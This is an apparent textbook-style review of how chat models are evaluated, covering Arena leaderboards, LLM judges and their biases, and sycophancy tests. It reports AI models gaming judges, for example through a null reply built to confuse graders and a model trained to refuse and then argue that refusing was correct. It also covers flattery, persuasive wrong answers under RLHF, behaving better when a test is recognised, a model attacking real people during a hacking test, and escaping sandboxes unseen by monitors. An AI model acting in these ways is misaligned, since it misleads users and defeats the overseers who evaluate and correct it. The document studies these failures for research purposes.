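The last win rate is 112% higher than the first, but knowledge as measured by MMLU did not improve. The models had adapted to the kind of prompt Arena users write, or to the kind of answer the judge rates highly for such prompts.

Arena also retires models. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's rating still reflects the prompts users sent while it was active. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues shifted the prompts from one kind of task to another, and retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four.

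### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The operators said they had published their policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. They said they showed the best models more often to improve users' experience. They objected that the 112% gain was measured on a fixed test judged by a model, without human votes, so it was not a gain on Arena itself.

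The two sides' figures for the share of open models are close. The operators put it at 40.9% and accused the paper of counting only 8.8%. But the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, a total of 38.6%.

The larger dispute is about how much private testing helps. The paper's simulation is hard to rely on because its summary reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while its main text reports about 50 points from 20. In their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that these figures depend entirely on how different the researchers assumed the variants to be. In the operators' own simulation, testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each raised the best score by about 11 points. A rough calculation supports this result. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of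 50 draws lies 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or about 14 points. Adding 9,000 new votes to the original 3,000 dilutes this inflation to between 3 and 4 points.

This answers the complaint about luck, but variants usually differ in substance too. According to the note, part of a benchmark's purpose is to help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the voters' favourite is also the most useful model. But private testing is a form of best-of-n in which Arena's voters replace the reward model, so it can also select for chattiness or flattery. New votes from the same kind of user would only confirm such a choice.

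### Changes to the rules

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to ban withdrawing scores and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. Arena's April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, do neither. Companies can still test several anonymous versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before testing ends. Arena also gives them conversations from these tests, so companies that test more still get more data.

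If a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena keeps the model's score marked "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. A company that offers a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it is not. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Since September 2025, it has discarded votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. It also filters out conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to, because those users could then vote for a favourite.

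### Arena as a company

Arena now sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this service reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June 2026. In October, investors put in $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes for 2026. Outsiders can check its calculations using the code and partial data it has published, but they can't check the votes it keeps private.

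Arena has also begun ranking models by measures other than votes. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks by what users do, such as downloading a file, expressing disapproval or trying again. Arena's *Product Changelog* describes AutoEvals, launched in July, which rank models using reward models trained on millions of Arena users' preferences. AutoEvals can rank a model without new votes, but a developer who tunes a model against them risks the overoptimisation that affects any reward model.

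### Controlled and representative samples

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, runs a rival ranking called Showdown. Users of its chat application occasionally see two answers side by side during their own conversations and choose one. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a Bradley–Terry fit that controls for length, formatting and loading time, since people may prefer an answer because it arrived sooner. In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat ranked first and Claude Opus 4.1 second.

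Bansal and Maini warn about companies that both sell training data and rank the resulting models. Even if such a company acts in good faith, its annotators may favour models that learned from their own answers. To illustrate this, Bansal and Maini fine-tuned one copy of a Mistral model on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then used GPT-4o and Claude to judge the results. Claude picked the model trained on its own answers 60.9% of the time, while GPT-4o was almost evenly split. Because the experiment used language models in place of people, it shows how the bias could arise but doesn't measure its size among human annotators.

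Researchers can instead recruit voters whose backgrounds are known, as Kirk and colleagues did for PRISM, which included a representative US sample. In the earlier example with programmers, a researcher could then weight the two groups by their share of the population instead of their share of the votes. But recruited panels are smaller, and a small panel can be representative and still be too noisy to distinguish two good models.

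## Using language models as judges

Collecting human votes on a new model can take weeks, which is too slow for a developer who wants to compare several versions during training. Developers therefore often use a strong language model, called an LLM judge, to grade the answers.

### Three ways to set up a judge

Zheng and colleagues, who built MT-Bench, described three set-ups. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score, which on MT-Bench ranges from 1 to 10. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a solution to check the answer against.

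Comparing every pair among 20 models takes 190 verdicts per question, while grading each answer separately takes only 20. But separate grades can miss small differences between answers, and they may shift when developers change the judge.

MT-Bench has ten two-turn questions in each of eight categories: writing, role-play, extracting information, reasoning, maths, coding, science and the humanities. In one maths question, the model has to find f(2), which is 0, for f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14. It then has to find an x for which f(x) = 0, which it can do from its first result. The judge's prompt has to contain both full conversations, because GPT-4 sometimes misidentified the earlier answer when the turns were in separate prompts.

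### Agreement with people

To validate the judge, Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models ranging from LLaMA 13B to GPT-4. They collected about 3,000 votes. The table shows how often two judges agreed on first-turn answers.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

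The 85% figure excludes ties, which removes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, and the team counted contradictory verdicts as ties, so the figure also excludes the pairs on which GPT-4 contradicted itself.

As with reward models, a judge that always picks the majority's choice will match a person more often than two people match each other, so GPT-4's higher agreement with people does not mean it is a better judge than a person.

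Easy pairs also raise the average agreement rate. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were similar in quality, and nearly always when they were far apart. If half the pairs are easy, with 98% agreement, and half are close, with 70%, the average is 84%. A developer comparing two versions of the same model will mostly see close pairs, so the 70% figure is more relevant.

### Biases in the 2023 judges

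The same researchers tested three judges for known weaknesses.

| Judge | Same verdict after the answers swap places | Fooled by a padded list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 8.7% |

To test for order bias, GPT-3.5 answered each question twice, and the judges compared the two answers in both orders. When a judge was inconsistent, it usually picked whichever answer came first. The test was hard, because even people could not always tell the answers apart. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive. A simpler remedy is to run the judge on both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. With many questions, developers can instead randomise the order so that the bias averages out.

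For the padding test, the team took 23 answers with numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer.

The evidence was inconclusive on whether models favour their own answers when judging. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, the other two also favoured some other models, and the data were limited.

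GPT-4 was also poor at marking maths. In 20 tests based on ten questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times. It could solve at least one of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answer in the prompt misled it. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate prompt and then giving it that solution as a reference reduced them to 3.

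### How current judges do

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Excluding ties, the judges agreed with MT-Bench's human votes 79% to 85% of the time, no better than GPT-4 did in 2023. The votes probably leave little room for improvement, because people disagree with one another so often.

Norman and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

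κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judges scored only 0.38 to 0.51, and the researchers conclude that raw percentages greatly overstate how well judges discriminate. Chance alone can't explain the gap, because 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.78 if chance agreement were a third. Much of the gap seems to come from ties, which the percentages leave out and the kappas apparently include. With ties included, the 2023 figures correspond to kappas of about 0.49 between GPT-4 and a person and 0.45 between two people, so the newer judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another.

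Progress is much clearer on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. GPT-4o picked it 67% of the time, GPT-5.4 81%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96% each. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge that predicts people's preferences well may still be bad at spotting errors.

The order of the answers still affects a judge's verdict. For the median judge, swapping the answers changed the verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. Running a judge repeatedly does not reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time, yet had the strongest order bias of any judge tested. These tests ran with the models' reasoning switched off, so judges that reason first may do better or worse.

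Order bias can be larger on other tasks. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that when four judges had to choose between two summaries, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second summary, though it had shown only a slight order bias on MT-Bench.

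*Tampered ML* (2026) suggests that the order in which a judge sees two papers can affect what it notices. Judges compared machine learning papers with versions containing a planted flaw, and often picked the original in only one of the two orders. In those cases, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw 92% of the time when explaining its correct choice, so it was able to find flaws that it failed to act on in the other order.

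Studies differ on whether judges favour longer answers and whether they favour their own (self-preference). Using a single grading prompt, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict. But in *Judging the Judges* (2026), most judges favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. Self-preference also differed between judges. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong sign that judges favoured models from their own family.

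### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions typical of what people typed into an early chatbot demo. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

AlpacaEval's designers at first did not correct for length, because people also preferred longer answers. Developers could therefore raise their scores just by making models wordier. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

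Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model preferred) = σ( q + φ · tanh(d / s) + t )

Here q is the model's advantage over the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and t accounts for the instruction's difficulty. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less and less. The corrected win rate is the average probability over all instructions with the length term set to zero.

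Suppose q is −0.4, φ is 1 and t is 0, and the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, so the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term, the predicted chance is σ(−0.4), or 40%.

With this correction, the baseline's win rates ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A developer might still try to cheat by truncating a model's weak answers, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues therefore shrink φ slightly towards zero. The correction also requires each model to write both long and short answers, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that AlpacaEval does not check for this.

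In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. Software sorted the prompts into about 4,000 topics, and GPT-4 Turbo counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity and a need for expert knowledge. The team kept prompts with at least six of these qualities, then drew two from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The judge model writes its own answer first, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It judges each pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per tested model.

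Arena-Hard separates models much better than MT-Bench. Among 20 leading models, 87.4% of pairs had confidence intervals that did not overlap, compared with 22.6% on MT-Bench. Testing a model cost about $20. Instructing Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. After a correction for length and formatting, similar to the one Arena uses, the detailed version scored slightly lower than the normal one.

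High correlations with Arena show that these tests rank a wide range of models much as voters do. The correlations are weaker evidence about small differences between two similar models. Models that differ widely are easy to rank, and including them raises the correlation, just as easy pairs raise a judge's agreement with people.

### Style and errors

Feuer and colleagues examined what influences Arena-Hard's verdicts. They asked the judge to rate answers on five criteria as well as overall, and averaged the ratings for each model. Across models, the correlation with the overall rating, averaged over four judges, was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This does not prove that style determines the verdict, because a judge's overall rating of an answer may influence its style rating.

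In their second, more direct experiment, they made one kind of change at a time to all the answers from a model that scored well.

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

Most users would probably mind a false answer more than a brief one. But the changes differ in size, since sarcasm affects every sentence while the factual error may affect only one. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the JudgeBench results suggest that stronger judges would catch more of the errors.

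### A reply that answers nothing

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a "null model", which gives the same reply to every prompt, could win comparisons without answering the prompts. Replies containing only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons, but the researchers then designed a reply to confuse the judge about what it was comparing.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified real model at the time |
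|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The researchers developed the text without using the benchmarks' questions, so keeping the questions secret would not have prevented it from working. Length correction even raised the null model's AlpacaEval score, which was 76.9% without the correction. Anyone reading a few of the model's replies would have noticed the problem, but a developer could use less obvious tricks.

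### Ranking models by how well they judge

One proposal is to rank models by how well they judge answers instead of grading the answers they write. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers, and again by how well their verdicts matched GPT-4o's. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.84 on AlpacaEval's instructions and 0.97 on Arena-Hard's. The researchers built a benchmark, AlignEval, on this finding. Combined with IFEval, it had a correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena across 23 models.

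The same labelled pairs work for every new model, so the method needs no new labels, and a model can't gain by writing longer or more polished answers. But the team had to discard more than half the pairs because GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, and the correlations were much lower without this step. The team also measured the correlation on models that developers had not tuned for the test. A developer who targeted AlignEval could train a model to judge well without improving its answers.

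### When judges supply both the reward and the score

Developers now use language models to write training answers, score them and test the resulting model. Yang and colleagues, for example, used a reward model to label answers during training and reported results on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which all use language models as judges. If the reward model and the test judge share a bias or miss the same errors, training can exploit this and raise the test score without improving the answers.

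Bansal and Maini's experiment suggested that a model can pick up a judge's preferences just by learning from its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) created student models by fine-tuning copies of two base models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The same three models then judged the students against each other. The leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If the students are equally good and each judge picks its own 60% of the time, the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

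With Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, the score on Arena-Hard was 37.1% for the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini, 25.4% for Llama and Gemini, and 1.0% for GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama may still be biased, because the score compares two judges with each other and would also be near zero if they shared a bias.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the "gold" judge and trained smaller Qwen 3 judges to imitate its scores. They then used the smaller judges' scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Training against judges that gave a score immediately led to ordinary overoptimisation.

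Judges that reasoned before scoring only appeared to solve this problem. The gold judge gave the resulting answers very high scores, but when the researchers read them, they found that the model had learned to deceive judges. It declined to do what the user asked and argued that declining was correct. This worked on the gold judge even though its prompt contained a rule against answers designed to win high scores. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models.

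### Defences

A rubric reduces the influence of a judge's own preferences, but only if the judge applies it correctly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that different kinds of judge, from different companies, made many of the same mistakes with the same rubric. Liu and colleagues gave their non-reasoning judges rubrics written by the gold judge, but training with these judges still failed to produce good models. Reference answers help more directly, as the maths test showed, but many open-ended requests have no single answer.

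Using several judges can cancel out their individual biases. For Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues combined GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.97 and reduced the advantage of OpenAI's models. However, judges may share the same mistakes, as groups of reward models do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as correct.

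Developers can also keep one judge out of training and use it only for the final test. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) does this with gpt-oss-120b, although one of its training judges, gpt-oss-20b, is from the same family. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) re-scored its results with a judge from another company, Claude Opus 4.8. The measured improvement was 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges, so the improvement did not depend on the original judges' shared origin. One of the researchers also labelled 48 items without seeing the verdicts of the original judge for factual support, and agreed with it 80% of the time. Because there were so few items, the margin of error is about 11 points either way.

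*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes a larger audit, from a project where LLM judges supplied both the reward and the test score. Three researchers rated 150 answers for harmfulness without knowing which model wrote them, how long it had trained or what score the judge had given. The judge agreed with the researchers almost as well as they agreed with one another, but it rated some kinds of answer as less harmful than they did. The team therefore used the judge's scores to track changes during training, not to measure how harmful the answers were in absolute terms. Audits should include answers from late in training, because a model may not learn to exploit the judge until then.

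## Bad behaviour that tests and satisfied users miss

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after automated tests, hands-on checks by experts and a trial with real users. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of such a failure. Each GPT-4o update combined many small post-training changes that OpenAI had first tested separately. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked it. The weights on these signals helped determine how the model behaved.

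The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, newer data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs reward has 20%, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the main reward's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish its weights, but they show how a moderate shift can reverse which answer training favours. Even when the lead is small, reinforcement learning can then make the model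 strongly inclined to flatter.

Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing ratings, choices and usage from a small number of users given the new version with those for the old one, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI weighed a few testers' unease against the otherwise good results and chose to launch.

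The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI presents the timeline, the added reward, the test results and the lack of a sycophancy test as facts, but calls its explanation of the cause an "early assessment". It says that each change may have contributed and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had explained the problem more simply, saying the company had focused too much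 on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one by one, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things. A model trained to earn those ratings would tend to do well whether or not its advice had improved.

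### Convincing people of wrong answers

People may also approve of an answer because they wrongly believe it is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes this more common. They used two tasks with known answers, so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers paid participants more for correct judgements and did not tell them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

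The models had 7 billion parameters and were trained with PPO. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, people had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests, and this reward matched their verdicts almost as well as their verdicts matched each other.

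| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Share of human judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

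Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it failed. The judges didn't become careless either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF.

After RLHF, the models were better at defending mistakes. Before it, a model might start by arguing for one answer and end by arguing for the other. RLHF made the arguments more consistent and the invented evidence more believable. It also made programs harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test a judge wrote. In one example, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the judge's first test, while the one written after RLHF passed all of the judge's tests but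 only 26.8% of the full set.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem seems to come from imperfect rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself. The result doesn't show that the models intended to deceive anyone, since training would favour persuasive errors whether or not they did. Judges with more time or expertise might catch more of these errors, and the researchers tested only small models on two tasks. But the judges' three minutes is probably longer than most people spend checking a chatbot's answer before rating it.

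### Feeling right after a quarrel

Advice about a quarrel usually has no answer key, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared assistants with people. They measured how often 11 models explicitly endorsed what a user had done, as a share of the replies that took a clear position. If 30 replies out of 100 endorse the user's action, 20 criticise it and 50 do neither, the rate is 60% (30 of 50).

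On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models' average endorsement rate was 47% higher than that of human answers. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had voted against the writer in all of these posts, but the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases. When statements described potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone, the models endorsed the actions 47% of the time. The human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, so they probably reflect American norms, as the researchers acknowledge.

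Two experiments then tested how such replies affect people. In the first, 804 participants read about a conflict and imagined themselves as the person asking for advice. They saw either a reply that endorsed this person's behaviour or one that agreed with the human verdict against it. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the model to endorse users about as often as commercial models do, and another to avoid this. Participants then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how the answers of those who got the sycophantic version differed from the others'.

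| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising | −1.45 (28% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |
| Rating of the reply's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The effects held after the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, and hardly depended on whether the reply sounded human or machine-like. One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

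An A/B test based on ratings or return visits would have favoured the version that left people less willing to apologise. It is harder to say whether this harmed them, because the experiments measured people's intentions right after the conversation, not what they later did. Everyone got advice from an AI, so the results don't separate the effect of flattery making people surer of themselves from the effect of the other version making them doubt themselves. In the second experiment, the researchers had only the participants' side of each story, and some participants may have been in the right.

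### Testing for sycophancy

One common test for flattery uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's stated view. The user might submit the same essay twice, saying once that they love it and once that they dislike it. If the model gives it 8 out of 10 the first time and 5 the second, the gap is 3 points. Sharma and colleagues used this approach to measure feedback on arguments. The test works without knowing how good the essay is, because the essay is the same both times. But it can't detect a model that flatters everyone equally, since a model that gives every essay a 9 has a gap of zero. It also misses flattery aimed at beliefs that the user only implies.

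Another test challenges the model after it has answered correctly, for example with "Are you sure?", and counts how often it changes its answer. The result is hard to interpret unless testers challenge wrong answers too, because otherwise a model that never changes its answers gets a perfect score, even though users could never correct it. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. When challenged, it abandons 24 of the right answers, or 30%, but corrects 15 of the 20 wrong ones, which leaves it with 71 right answers.

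Tests of this kind also need questions with right answers, and they measure agreement with an explicit claim. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user saying, "I think I did something wrong". If the model replies that the user did what was right for them, it disagrees with the claim, so a test of agreement would score the reply as independent, although it is probably what the user hoped to hear. Comparing the reply with a human verdict, as Cheng and colleagues did, can reveal both this kind of flattery and flattery that never varies, but someone has to choose whose verdict to use.

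Both methods usually involve only one or two turns. To detect slower changes, developers can have one model play the user for many turns while another grades the conversation. The simulated user might express more distress with each message, or grow more attached to a false idea. Lu and colleagues found that models drifted away from their usual character in emotional conversations, which a single question would not have shown. However, a simulated user may be less persistent than a real one, and the grader may overlook problems in a reply because it is warm. Even a long simulation covers only one conversation, while someone may use an assistant with memory for months.

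No single test covers all of this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, simulations of deployment, and adversarial audits, which try to expose bad behaviour. But almost any test is less useful if the model can detect that it is being tested.

### When the model recognises the test

If a model behaves better when it believes that someone is testing it, the test result will be too good. Let a be the share of test conversations in which the model recognises the test, p its rate of bad behaviour when it doesn't, and q its rate when it does. The test then measures

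observed rate = (1 − a) · p + a · q

Suppose the model behaves badly in 10% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, the observed rate is 5%. If it recognises 96% of them, the rate is 0.4%, so 500 test conversations would contain about 2 failures instead of 50. Running more tests would measure the 0.4% more precisely but wouldn't bring it closer to 10%.

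The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published its latest findings in December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless, so 96% is at most an upper limit on how often Claude recognised that test or changed its behaviour because of it.

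For the system card published with the release of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or nothing in the system card about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the audit's results.

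A more direct test is to change what a model believes about its situation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

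Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right choice less often in tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions.

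These findings may be compatible, since peralice's line both announced the benchmark and mentioned what it measured. They suggest developers should check what a model predicts a test will reward, not only whether it detects the test. They also mean developers can't correct for test awareness by adjusting every result to be slightly worse. OpenAI has begun directly tracking the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use.

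A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it thinks the situation is simulated.

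### Watching models in use

If tests before release are less reliable, developers have to rely more on catching bad behaviour afterwards, often by having a second model read an agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

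One reason is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. According to figures in 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

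AISI also asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the rise in undetected escapes will reverse by itself.

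These figures concern agents carrying out tasks. Detecting flattery would pose another difficulty, because a flattering conversation may contain nothing that looks like an attack. A monitor would have to assess whether the assistant's agreement with the user was justified, often based on only the user's account.

### Behaviour as a condition of release

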